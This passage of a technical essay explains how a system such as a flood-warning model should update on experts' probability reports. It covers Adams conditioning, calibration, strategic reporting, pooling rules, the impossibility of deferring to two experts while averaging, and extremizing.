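Adams conditioning also helps with reports about the strength of evidence. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (Bergstra, 2018) applies it to forensic experts in court. The expert first tells the judge or jury how probable a piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and they adopt those figures by Adams conditioning. The expert then confirms that the evidence is real, and the judge or jury conditions on it. Bergstra argues that an expert who strictly follows the theory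 of subjective probability cannot give both reports at once. This makes sense because anyone already certain of the evidence gives it probability 1 under every hypothesis. A flood system should likewise learn how reliable a gauge is before conditioning on its reading.

### Later evidence

Suppose an engineer has told the system that a high gauge reading has a probability of 0.60 if a flood is coming and 0.15 if not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The system has adopted the hydrologist's 30% probability of a flood, and then the gauge reads high. If the hydrologist's forecast didn't use this reading or anything that overlaps with it, the odds of a flood go from 3/7 to 12/7. The probability of a flood is now 0.63, and the probability of crop failure is 0.58.

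A designer who wants the hydrologist's number to last might write code that resets the flood probability to 0.30 after every update. Engineers call this clamping. A clamped system cannot learn about floods from the gauge, and it would keep its credence at 0.30 even after learning that the crop had failed. Clamping makes sense for a "what if" calculation, such as the expected cost of repairs assuming a 30% flood risk, but it is a poor way to store a belief.

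If the hydrologist had already used the reading, the system should stay at 0.30, or it would count the reading twice, as with the satellite image. The hydrologist may instead have seen a gauge upstream, which would make a high reading downstream less informative. The system then needs the likelihood ratio of the new reading given what the hydrologist already knew. If that ratio is 1.5, the probability of a flood rises only to 0.39.

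A system that adopts an expert's probability outright can discard evidence the expert hasn't seen. If a gauge reading raises the system's credence from 0.10 to 0.31 and a hydrologist then says 30%, adopting that number sets the credence to 0.30 and removes the effect of the reading. This is right if the hydrologist had already seen the reading and wrong otherwise. A time stamp on the hydrologist's message isn't enough to tell, because a forecast sent at noon may rest on data from the day before.

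### Withdrawing a report

When an expert retracts a forecast or engineers find that a sensor was broken, the system has to remove a report it has already used. It can't do this from the current table alone because, as Richardson points out, the result of an update with full trust doesn't determine the beliefs that came before it.

Restoring the old credence is also wrong if other evidence has arrived since. Suppose the system went from 0.10 to 0.30 on the hydrologist's report and then to 0.63 on an independent gauge reading. If the hydrologist now withdraws the forecast, going back to 0.10 would discard the gauge reading too. The system should instead divide the current odds, 12/7, by the report's Bayes factor, 27/7. This gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31, the same as if the system had updated only on the gauge reading.

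Dividing out a withdrawn report's factor fails if the report was 0% or 100%, because the report set a row of the table to zero and no factor can restore it. Division can also mislead if a later report imposed a final probability. Suppose the hydrologist said 30% for a flood, the agronomist then said 50% for crop failure, and the system imposed each number once. If the hydrologist withdraws, dividing out the first factor leaves crop failure at 0.36. Starting again from the original table and imposing only the agronomist's number leaves it at 0.50. The second answer is better if the agronomist worked independently and meant 50% as a final opinion. If the agronomist relied on the hydrologist's forecast, neither answer is reliable, and the system should request a new number.

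The safest design keeps the original table and a log of every change to it, so that the system can delete an entry and reapply the rest. Each entry should record the source, the exact proposition and number, and whether the system treated the number as a final probability, a conditional probability or a likelihood ratio. It should also list the data and other reports the source used, and include an identifier for the message so that the system can recognise copies. If storage allows only a summary, the system should at least keep its odds before and after each report.

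## Treating one expert's report as evidence

The hydrologist supplies the 30% but not the two likelihoods that the flood system needs to treat it as evidence. The designer has to get those from past forecasts or from a model of the hydrologist.

### The update

Suppose the system expects to hear "30%" in 45% of flood years and 15% of other years. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing "30%" raises the odds of a flood from 1/9 to 3/9 and the system's credence from 0.10 to 0.25. Counting years gives the same answer. In 1,000 years there are about 100 floods, and the hydrologist says "30%" before 45 of them and in 135 of the 900 years without a flood. A quarter of those 180 reports precede a flood. If the report is relevant to the crop only as evidence about the flood, the probability of crop failure becomes 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.35.

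Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the result. Likelihoods of 3% and 1% would also give 0.25, so the system doesn't have to know how often the hydrologist reports exactly 30% rather than 29% or 31%. The method is therefore less demanding than the count of 202 probabilities suggested.

A report of 30% can also lower the system's credence, even if that credence starts at 10%. A cautious hydrologist might say "30%" in 60% of ordinary years but in only 20% of flood years, and give a higher figure in the other flood years. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, and the credence falls to 0.036.

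### What full deference implies

To land exactly on 0.30, the system needs the ratio of about 3.9 calculated earlier. A system that would adopt any number x the hydrologist might report needs the right ratio for each one:

P(report x | F) / P(report x | not-F) = [x/(1 − x)] / [0.10/0.90].

For "5%" the ratio is 0.47, and for "60%" it is 13.5. Deferring to the hydrologist therefore commits the system to specific assumptions about how the hydrologist's reports vary with floods. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) defines an expert as someone whose prediction you would adopt unchanged. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) describes the easiest case for deference, in which a person with no information of their own receives one calibrated forecast.

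The earlier requirement that a deferring system's prior equal the average report it expects follows from the law of total probability. If X is the number the hydrologist will report, P(F) is the sum of P(F|X = x) P(X = x) over the possible reports. For a deferring system P(F|X = x) is just x, so

P(F) = Σ x P(X = x).

A designer can check the system's prior against the expert's past reports. If the hydrologist's past flood probabilities for this river average 0.18, a system with a prior of 0.10 can't both expect similar reports and plan to defer to them. Either the prior is too low or the hydrologist's probabilities are too high, and checking how often the river flooded in those years will help the designer tell which.

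An expert can pass the check without deserving deference. Someone who reports "30%" in a randomly chosen fifth of years and "5%" in the rest has an average of 0.10 but knows nothing about the river. If a hydrologist who does deserve deference gives the same two reports with the same frequencies, the likelihoods follow from those frequencies and the 0.10 average. The hydrologist reports "30%" before 0.30 × 0.20/0.10 = 60% of floods and in 0.70 × 0.20/0.90 = 15.6% of other years.

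Experts who all deserve deference can still differ greatly in usefulness. DeGroot's perfect forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, so our system would expect "100%" with probability 0.10. A useless forecaster just repeats the system's own 10%. DeGroot calls one expert at least as refined as another if we could imitate the second's reports by adding randomness to the first's. Suppose a second hydrologist says "20%" in a third of years and "5%" otherwise. We can produce reports with the same statistics from the first hydrologist's by changing every "30%" to "20%" and, whenever the first says "5%", rolling a die and changing it to "20%" on a six. If the two charge the same fee and the designer can hire only one, the first is at least as good a choice for any decision.

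### Track records and calibration curves

The most direct source of likelihoods is a record of the hydrologist's past forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose the system has 200 forecasts, 20 of which preceded floods.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist said "30%" | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Hydrologist said something else | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The likelihoods of a "30%" report are 8/20 when a flood follows and 32/180 when none does, a ratio of 2.25, which takes the system from 0.10 to 0.20. The first row gives the same answer, since 8 of the 40 reports of "30%" preceded a flood. Plotting the frequency of floods against each stated probability gives a calibration curve. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) uses the same figures for rain, where the consumer might best read a quoted 30% as 20%. Replacing the stated number in this way is called recalibration.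 Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, point out that a poorly calibrated forecaster can still be useful. If it rains on only half the days a meteorologist rates at 2/3, we can simply read 2/3 as 1/2.

The two calculations agree here because floods followed 10% of the recorded forecasts, the same as the system's prior. On a river that floods in 30% of years, the ratio of 2.25 would raise a prior of 0.30 to 0.49, while the calibration curve would lower it to 0.20. If the hydrologist already allows for each river's flood rate, the curve is the better guide, because a forecast of "30%" for a river that often floods is mildly reassuring. The ratio is the better guide if the source ignores flood rates, like a detector trained on equal numbers of flood and dry years.

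A good calibration curve can still mislead a system that knows something the hydrologist doesn't. Suppose that floods follow 30 of 100 reports of "30%", so the reports are calibrated, but the system also knows the level of an upstream reservoir. Floods followed 5 of the 50 reports made when the reservoir was low and 25 of the 50 made when it was full. When the reservoir is low, the system should respond to "30%" with a credence of 0.10. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that calibration can be usefully defined only relative to a decision maker. In this example, the hydrologist is calibrated for the public but not for the system.

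### A model on the log-odds scale

Few experts have said "30%" often enough for a count to be reliable. A parametric model lets the system learn from forecasts of 20% and 40% as well. Lindley and colleagues model the log-odds of the stated probability, which we can call q. In flood years q follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m₁. In other years its mean is m₂, and the variance v is the same in both. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then [(q − m₂)² − (q − m₁)²]/2v. The q² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line:

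new log-odds = old log-odds + b(q − c), where b = (m₁ − m₂)/v and c = (m₁ + m₂)/2.

Here c is the neutral report, which leaves the system's credence unchanged, and b is how strongly the system responds to reports above or below c. Full deference requires b = 1 and c equal to the system's prior. If v is 1, for example, the two means have to be −1.70 and −2.70. Even a hydrologist who deserves full deference would then typically say about 15% before a year with a flood and 6% before a year without one.

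Suppose the hydrologist is overconfident and states log-odds twice as far from the river's usual −2.20 as the evidence warrants. The system should then use b = 1/2 and move half the distance. Its log-odds go from −2.20 to −2.20 + ½ × 1.35 = −1.52, a credence of 0.18. If the hydrologist is too timid, b should be greater than 1. The neutral report is 10% in each column of the table.

| Report | Credence if b = ½ | Credence if b = 1 | Credence if b = 2 |
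|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

A listener can reasonably end up more confident than the expert. Lindley and colleagues give the extreme example of a meteorologist who always says 0.6 before rainy days and 0.4 before dry ones. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6. In their less extreme example, the listener starts at 0.50 and b is 1.6, so a report of 0.67 raises the listener's probability to 0.75.

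A low b can come from noise as well as exaggeration. Lindley and colleagues split v into two parts, the variation in the expert's considered opinion and the error in expressing it as a number. If the means are 1 apart and each part has a variance of 1, b is again 1/2. The discount is the same, but exaggeration is less harmful because the system can correct for it. Once the system knows that a hydrologist doubles every distance, it can recover the original opinion exactly, but it cannot remove random error from a single report.

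"Overconfident" can also mean that an expert's numbers are too close to 0 or 1, in which case the correction should pull them towards 0.50, not towards the flood rate. So if an overconfident hydrologist says 30%, a designer who halves the distance in log-odds to the flood rate gets 0.18, while one who halves the distance to 0.50 gets 0.40. The designer has to use past records to determine which correction is right. Logistic regression does this by fitting a line, a + bq, to past outcomes, where q is the expert's log-odds and a and b are chosen to give the lowest log loss. With b = ½, a value of −1.10 for a gives the pull towards the flood rate of 10%, and a value of 0 gives the pull towards 50%.

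The correction is a straight line only if the hydrologist's reports have the same variance in flood years as in other years, which Lindley and colleagues assumed to simplify the algebra. If the reports vary more in flood years, the correction is a curve, and a designer with enough data should check for that.

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider a decision maker who can specify even less, only the average report to expect. Under a consistency condition, Bayes' theorem then leads to a weighted average of the prior and the reported probability. With one expert, we can work out the form of the rule from a general version of the average-report check. The system's credences after all the possible reports must average to its prior, whether it defers or not, so a linear rule has to be

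new credence = 0.10 + w × (report − average report).

Suppose the AI starts with a credence of 0.10 and gives the hydrologist's report a weight of 0.5. If the hydrologist's reports average 0.10, a report of 30% raises the AI's credence to 0.20. If they average 0.15, the same report raises it to 0.175. The AI still needs a basis for choosing the weight, which can't be too large. With an average of 0.15 and a weight of 1, a report of 0% would give a credence of −0.05.

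### Short track records

Suppose a new hydrologist has said "30%" five times, and floods followed three of those reports. Five reports are too few to justify reading "30%" as 60%. The system can also use the records of other hydrologists, whose reports of "30%" preceded floods a quarter of the time, by adding 20 imaginary forecasts with 5 floods to the new hydrologist's record. The estimate becomes 8/25, or 0.32. If floods eventually follow 60 of the hydrologist's first 100 such reports, the estimate becomes 65/120, or about 0.54. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The system should add more imaginary forecasts the more alike hydrologists are, and 20 is too few if they are nearly all alike.

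*Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) takes a related approach to experts who estimate a quantity instead of a probability. Its model allows an expert's bias to vary with the true value, which would suit a hydrologist who judges small floods well but underestimates large ones.

The estimate of 0.32 has a plausible range of roughly 0.15 to 0.50. The system can use 0.32 for a decision about this year's flood, but it should also store the range, because a wide range means the next few outcomes should change the estimate a lot.

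If the system has no record of the expert's past forecasts, it can start from a guess about how skilled the expert is. Suppose it gives equal probability to two kinds of hydrologist. A skilled one says "30%" before 60% of floods and in 15.6% of other years, while an unskilled one says it in 20% of years regardless. Averaging the two gives likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.178, so "30%" raises the credence in a flood to 0.20. Both kinds say "30%" equally often overall, so the report alone doesn't change the probability that the hydrologist is skilled. That probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the river then floods, and falls to 0.44 if it doesn't. One year is weak evidence of skill, and the starting guess is a prior about experts that needs its own justification.

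### Selective and strategic reports

The likelihood of a report depends on both what the expert believes and how the report reached the system. Suppose a hydrologist estimates the chance of a flood each year, always at 30% or 5%, and phones only when it is 30%. A call should raise the system's credence from 10% to 30%, and silence should lower it to 5%. If the system ignores silence, its credence will be 30% in the one-fifth of years with a call and stay at 10% in the rest. It will then average 14% instead of 10%, so the system will overestimate the risk of flooding in the long run.

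How the expert was chosen can matter even more. Suppose ten skilled hydrologists study the river and a newspaper quotes one who says "30%". If the newspaper picked that hydrologist at random, the system should move to 0.30. If it looked for anyone who was worried, the evidence is only that at least one of the ten said "30%". Assuming their reports are independent given the outcome, at least one will say "30%" before nearly every flood, but also in 82% of years without a flood. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, and the credence rises only to 0.12. A commenter in *a bayesian updating on expert opinions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, names this kind of selection as the main problem with updating on human experts.

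Experts may also skew their numbers to influence the decision. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys two largely separate literatures. Bayesian work usually assumes that experts are honest and treats them as a mechanism that generates data, while game-theoretic work models what an expert with a stake in the outcome would choose to say. In the flood example, a hydrologist employed by a levee builder might say "30%" whenever that is the honest estimate and also half the time when the honest estimate is 5%. The likelihoods become 0.80 and 0.58, and the credence rises only to 0.13. If the hydrologist says "30%" every year, the report does not change the credence.

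Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the classic one in Valsecchi's survey, explains why a conflict of interest may prevent an expert from communicating exact numbers. An expert who knows the true state sends a message to a decision maker, and the two prefer different actions. In equilibrium, the messages reveal only which of a limited number of ranges the truth lies in, and they become more precise as the two parties' interests converge. There is also always an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores every message and the expert has no reason to send a meaningful one. For a designer, this suggests reading "30%" from an expert with a stake in the decision as "high", and estimating how often floods follow "high".

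A correction fitted to past reports can also stop working once the expert knows about it. A hydrologist who learns that the system moves only half the distance to a reported probability can say "62%" to bring it to 30%. According to Valsecchi's account of a later model by Sobel, repeated dealings help because an expert whose claims the decision maker can check afterwards has reason to build a reputation for honesty. Paying the hydrologist by log loss gives a similar incentive if the payment outweighs whatever the hydrologist stands to gain from the decision.

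## Combining several experts

Suppose the flood system starts with a probability of 0.10, two hydrologists each say "30%", and the system would adopt either forecast if it had only that one. If the hydrologists used the same data in the same way, the second forecast adds nothing and the system should end up at 0.30. If their evidence is independent given the truth, the system should end up at about 0.62. Independence here means that once we know whether the river floods, one hydrologist's forecast doesn't help predict the other's.

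Counting years explains the two answers. Suppose, as before, that each hydrologist says "30%" before 60% of floods and in 15.6% of other years, and that there are 100 floods in 1,000 years. If the two always agree, they both say "30%" before 60 floods and in 140 other years, so the probability of a flood is 60/200, or 0.30. If they are independent, they both say it before 36 floods (60% of 60) and in about 22 other years (15.6% of 140), so the probability is 36/58, or 0.62. It is higher because independent hydrologists rarely both say "30%" in a year without a flood.

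Satopää and colleagues give a simpler example. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees the chosen coin land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from their reports alone which answer is right.

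### The formula for independent evidence

As with a single expert, a report x that the system would adopt multiplies the odds of a flood by [x/(1 − x)] / [r/(1 − r)], where r is the prior. When the experts are independent given the truth, the system can multiply these factors together. With n experts, and L standing for log-odds, the result is

L(posterior) = L(x₁) + … + L(xₙ) − (n − 1) × L(r).

For the two hydrologists this is −0.85 − 0.85 + 2.20 = 0.50, or a probability of 0.62. Each expert has already allowed for the river's flood rate, so adding n reports counts that rate n times, and the last term removes the n − 1 extra copies. Without this correction, the two reports of 30% would give 0.16, because the system would count the rarity of floods twice. Omitting the correction can also make the result too high. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives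 an example with a prior of 0.80 and two independent reports of 8/9. Adding the log-odds without the correction gives 0.985 instead of the correct 0.941.

Kenny Easwaran and three co-authors derived a more general version of the formula in 2016 and emphasised that experts can reinforce each other. If one hydrologist says 30% and the other 60%, the system should move to 85%, which is higher than either number, because both have found reasons to think a flood more likely than usual and the system should take both sets of reasons into account. Reports of 30% and 5% partly offset each other and give 17%. A report of 10% changes nothing.

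The formula assumes that everyone started from the same prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, show what to do when they didn't. In their main example, two people study a coin of unknown bias, each starting with every bias equally likely. One gets 5 heads in 20 flips and the other gets 15 in 20. Averaging their final opinions gives a curve with two humps. Multiplying the opinions and rescaling gives exactly the opinion someone would reach after seeing all 40 flips. If one of them had started from a different prior, the other would also need to divide by that prior.

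If a hydrologist started at 5% and now says 30%, the hydrologist's evidence multiplied the odds by 8.1. Applying the same factor to the flood system's odds raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.47. But the 5% might reflect knowledge of the river that the system lacks, and dividing out the hydrologist's starting odds would discard that knowledge. Pettigrew and Weisberg allow for this possibility. Multiplying the system's odds by the hydrologist's current odds, without the division, amounts to merging the two priors and then adding everyone's evidence. This is reasonable when the expert's starting opinion deserves some weight of its own.

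### How much the experts share

Experts usually share some training and data. If the system knows what they share, it can update on that first and use the result as r. Suppose both hydrologists read a seasonal forecast that alone would raise the system's credence to 0.20. Their two reports of 30% then give 0.42 instead of 0.62. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, points out that updating on the shared evidence first is often impossible, because part of being a non-expert is not knowing what the experts have in common.

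Experts who learn separate facts aren't necessarily independent given the truth either. Satopää and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which we can adapt to a harbour that floods on half of all stormy days. One forecaster knows only whether the tide is high, and the other knows only whether the wind is onshore. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. On a day with a high tide and an onshore wind, both forecasters say 60%. If the chance of flooding is 80% when both conditions hold and 40% otherwise, the right answer that day is 80%. If the chance is 60% when at least one condition holds and 20% when neither does, the right answer is 60%. Each forecaster's numbers are the same in the two cases, so the formula gives 69% in both.

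Weatherson's marble cases specify the overlap exactly. Carmen has an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles. She marks one with invisible ink, puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to Ivy. Ivy can't see the mark, so if she counts seven white marbles, her credence that the marked marble is white is 0.7. Carmen then swaps the nine unmarked marbles for a fresh random nine and shows the jar to Zack. Someone who hears 0.7 from both can work out what each of them saw, and should have a credence of 0.84. If the urn were 10% white and each jar held three white marbles, that credence should be 0.62, the same as the flood system's.

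In the second case, Carmen swaps only some of the nine marbles, and the listener knows how many. Weatherson calculated the exact answers and found that they move away from 0.5 in nearly a straight line as the number of swapped marbles rises. This suggests an approximation, where k is the proportion of the evidence that is independent:

credence = (1 − k) × geometric average + k × answer for independent evidence.

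The geometric average here is the probability whose log-odds are the average of the experts' log-odds. If the hydrologists share half their evidence, the approximation gives ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.62 = 0.46. Weatherson expects other priors to behave much like 0.5, but the exact answer departs further from a straight line for rare events. With an urn that is 10% white, three white marbles in each jar and four of the nine swapped, the exact answer is 0.41 and the approximation gives 0.44. The approximation is still close enough for most purposes, since k is usually a guess.

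A system that doesn't know k can learn something about it from the reports, because agreement is evidence of a common source as well as of a flood. Suppose the system gives equal probability to the hydrologists sharing everything and to their being independent. Hydrologists who share everything both say "30%" in 20% of years, and independent ones do so in only 5.8%. When both say it, the probability that they share everything rises from 0.50 to 0.78. The right credence in a flood is 0.30 if they share everything and 0.62 if they are independent, so the system's credence should be 0.37 rather than 0.46, the simple average.

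Overlap matters more as the number of experts grows. Suppose that the bell-curve model of log-odds used earlier for one expert applies to each of several hydrologists, and that ρ is the correlation between any two hydrologists' log-odds among years with the same outcome. Then n identical reports provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows the system's credence when every hydrologist says 30%.

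| Number of hydrologists | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

With ρ = 0.5, any number of hydrologists together provide no more evidence than two independent ones would. With ρ = 0, combining the reports of ten hydrologists makes a flood nearly certain even though each thinks it unlikely. That would be correct if they were independent, but ten hydrologists studying the same river never are, so it is dangerous for a system to assume independence by default. A designer with past reports can estimate ρ by separating flood years from other years and measuring the correlation between experts' reports within each group.

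### When one expert knows more

Weatherson's third case adds a difference in how much the experts know. Carmen puts the marked marble in a jar with 19 others and tosses a coin to decide who sees the jar first. That person reports a credence rounded to the nearest 0.1. Carmen then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the jar to the other person, who also reports a credence. The listener hears both numbers but does not learn who saw the jar first.

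If the experts report 0.6 and 0.8, the listener should end up at 0.797, and if they report 0.4 and 0.9, at 0.900. In general, the listener should stay close to whichever report is further from the prior, or in Weatherson's words, listen to the expert with "the hottest take". Benjamin Levinstein had called this Thrasymachus' Principle. It works here because an expert with more evidence will usually have moved further from the prior. When the two reports are about equally far from the prior, the listener can't tell which expert saw more evidence, so reports of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.500.

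In the flood case, the principle favours a report of 30% over one of 12%, because 30% is further from 10%. But it assumes that both hydrologists deserve deference. An overconfident hydrologist also gives extreme numbers, so the system should adjust each expert's probability for miscalibration before applying the principle.

None of the three cases covers experts who know each other's numbers and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that in models of this kind, experts who know each other's credences must agree. Real experts often disagree anyway, and Weatherson regards how to handle this as the biggest open question in the area. A designer can avoid part of the problem by collecting each hydrologist's number before the hydrologists talk to each other.

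### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Pooling rules are formulas that combine experts' reported probabilities without a model of the experts. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, recommends Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) for an up-to-date account. The two best-known rules are linear (or arithmetic) pooling, which averages the probabilities, and geometric pooling, which averages the log-odds. The table compares both rules, with equal weights, to the formula for independent experts with a prior of 0.10.

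| Reports | Arithmetic | Geometric | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 30% and 5% | 0.175 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The arithmetic average is the easiest rule to compute and explain. Unlike the geometric average, it also gives the same answer however finely the experts divide the possibilities. Suppose one hydrologist gives 25% to a minor flood and 5% to a major one, and another gives the reverse. Both put the chance of a flood at 30%. If the system takes the geometric average of the three-way forecasts (minor, major, none) and rescales, the chance of a flood falls to 24%.

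Geometric pooling has a different advantage. When everyone sees the same new evidence, it gives the same result whether the system pools before or after updating. Suppose two hydrologists say 30% and 5%, and then a gauge reading with a likelihood ratio of 4 arrives. If the system takes the arithmetic average and then updates on the reading, it reaches 46%. If the hydrologists update first and the system then averages their probabilities, it reaches 40%. The geometric average gives 38% in either order. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, John Hawthorne and Lara Buchak made this case against linear pooling in 2015, and Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart have also defended geometric pooling. The formula for independent experts also gives the same result in either order, provided the system updates its own prior on the reading too.

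Both averages satisfy unanimity, the principle that if all the experts report the same number, the answer is that number. Weatherson rejects unanimity because of the first marble case, where a listener who knows what was in both jars should have a credence of 0.84 after two reports of 0.7. This follows from ordinary conditioning alone, and I find it convincing. Unanimity is right when the experts have the same evidence, in which case their reports differ only by mistakes. Satopää and colleagues similarly argue that averaging suits forecasters who apply one method to the same data and make small separate errors. If two hydrologists run the same model on the same rainfall and get 28% and 32%, the system should settle on about 30%.

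### Why averaging clashes with deference

In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow proves that a system can't defer to either hydrologist when it hears only that one and average their probabilities when it hears both, unless it is certain that they will agree. Richard Bradley proved the same thing independently, and Pettigrew and Weisberg trace the result to a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera.

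Suppose each hydrologist will say either 30% or 5%. The first says 30%, so the system moves to 0.30. If the second also says 30%, the system will stay there, and if the second says 5%, it will drop to 0.175. But, as before, its present credence must be the average of those it might move to, and that average is below 0.30 unless the system is certain that the second hydrologist will say 30%. The same holds with the hydrologists swapped, so the two can never disagree.

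Gallow's proof covers two reports, A and B, with any set of possible values and any fixed positive weights that sum to 1. Given that A is a, the system's expected final credence is a weighted average of a and the expected value of B. Deference requires this average to equal a, so the expected value of B must also be a. Likewise, given that B is b, the expected value of A is b. The expected values of AB, A² and B² are therefore equal. This makes the expected value of (A − B)² zero, so the reports are certain to be the same.

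Snow Zhang extended the result from fixed weights to every rule whose result lies strictly between two different reports, including geometric pooling, as long as the reports can take only finitely many values. The hydrologist example shows why. If the first expert gives the highest probability any expert could give, such a rule can only lower the system's probability.

Weatherson's 2026 paper constructs an exception using the fact that there may be no highest report when infinitely many are possible. In the example, an event happens if the sum of three random quantities is positive. One expert knows the first quantity and the other knows the first two, but the listener doesn't know which expert is which. The listener should defer to either expert after hearing only that one, but should choose a probability between their reports after hearing both. If the experts report 75% and 90%, the listener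 should arrive at 88%. The weights vary with the reports because the expert with the more extreme number is probably better informed.

Experts who report whole percentages can give only 101 different numbers, so Zhang's result applies to the flood system. But if Weatherson's two experts rounded to whole percentages, the system would have to depart from exact deference by at most half a percentage point. Few designers would mind, so Zhang's result is not much of an objection to choosing a probability between two reports when one expert knows more than the other.

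Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Gallow would give up deferring to both experts. In one of Gallow's examples, two forecasters each say 1/3 or 2/3, and all four combinations are equally likely. A listener can coherently average the two forecasts, but only by adopting a probability of 5/12 after hearing a single forecast of 1/3. Another option is to rank the experts, as mentioned earlier. *Serving two epistemic masters* (2024) extends Gallow's result to more pooling rules and raises a doubt about the result's assumptions, which make our trust in one expert depend on features of the other. Weatherson keeps deference and gives up averaging, because the marble cases are clear examples of rational deference to two experts. Weatherson's choice seems better for the flood system. If each hydrologist has earned deference separately, the designer has good reason to keep it, whereas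 averaging is attractive mainly because it is convenient.

### Pushing the average outwards

Forecasters who combine many probabilities often average them and then move the result closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. If each person has only part of the evidence, the average is too cautious. Satopää and colleagues use a model to explain how far to move it. In the model, the evidence consists of many small particles for and against an event. Each forecaster sees some of the particles, and the event happens if the total of all the particles is positive.

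Suppose two forecasters both say 70%, the prior is 50%, and each has seen 30% of the evidence. If they saw the same evidence, the correct combined probability is 70%. If half of what each saw overlaps, it is 77%. If nothing overlaps, it is 92%, which is higher than the 84% given by the formula for independent experts. In this model the outcome depends on the sum of all the particles of evidence, so even forecasters with no evidence in common are not independent given the truth.

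A test of the overlap model used probabilities for 123 world events from 44 "superforecasters", the top performers from the previous year of a forecasting tournament. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.132 for the arithmetic average, 0.128 for the average of the log-odds and 0.123 for the overlap model. Giving every event a probability equal to the proportion of events that happened would have scored 0.152. The gain is modest, but the model required no training on past outcomes. Teams of superforecasters needed little or no extremizing, which is consistent with the model because they were well informed and shared what they knew.

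Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 methods on three datasets. One concerned whether 25 published findings would replicate, and the other two covered 155 and 304 world events. In two of the three, participants gave estimates, discussed their reasons and then estimated again, following a structured procedure. In every dataset, an extremized average was the best method on at least three of four measures, and the simple average was among the worst on at least two. But the differences were small, with Brier scores ranging across methods from 0.11 to 0.15 in the first dataset and from 0.09 to 0.10 in the second. The extremized average also had an advantage, because Hanea and colleagues used the known outcomes to choose how strongly to extremize.

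They warn that extremizing works only when the average is usually on the right side of 0.5, as it was more than 84% of the time in their data. For rare events, extremizing can also push the average in the wrong direction. The setting they used for the replication data turns an average of 0.60 into 0.77, but it turns 0.30 into 0.06. If two worried hydrologists gave an average of 0.30, the flood system would therefore end up below its prior of 0.10. The system should push the average away from that prior instead of away from 0.5. Hanea and colleagues mention a similar proposal and object that the base rate is usually unknown, but a river with a long flood record is an exception.

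### When the relationship is unknown

Chen and colleagues look for rules for combining two experts' reports that do reasonably well whatever the relationship between the experts. In their model, a hidden condition sets the chance of the event to one of two values, such as a patient's low or high risk. The person combining the reports doesn't know the two values, how likely each is, or how the experts get their information. A rule's regret is the average squared difference between its answer and that of an ideal Bayesian who knows all of this and sees the experts' evidence.

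| Rule for combining two reports | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.0625 |
| Independence formula, with the average report as the prior | 0.0311 |
| 0.585 times the sum of the log-odds | 0.0255 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.0234 |

A regret of 0.0625 corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points, and a regret of 0.0255 to a typical error of 16 points. The third rule is a geometric average with mild extremizing, since it multiplies the sum by slightly more than the 0.5 used in plain geometric pooling. No rule can do much better in the worst case.

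These figures assume that the experts' evidence is independent given the hidden condition. If the evidence can be related in any way, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.25, and a rule that ignores both experts and always answers 0.5 achieves it. To see why, suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. If each expert sees a different switch, both always report 50%. Together they have enough information to know whether the machine will fail, but nobody could work that out from their reports.

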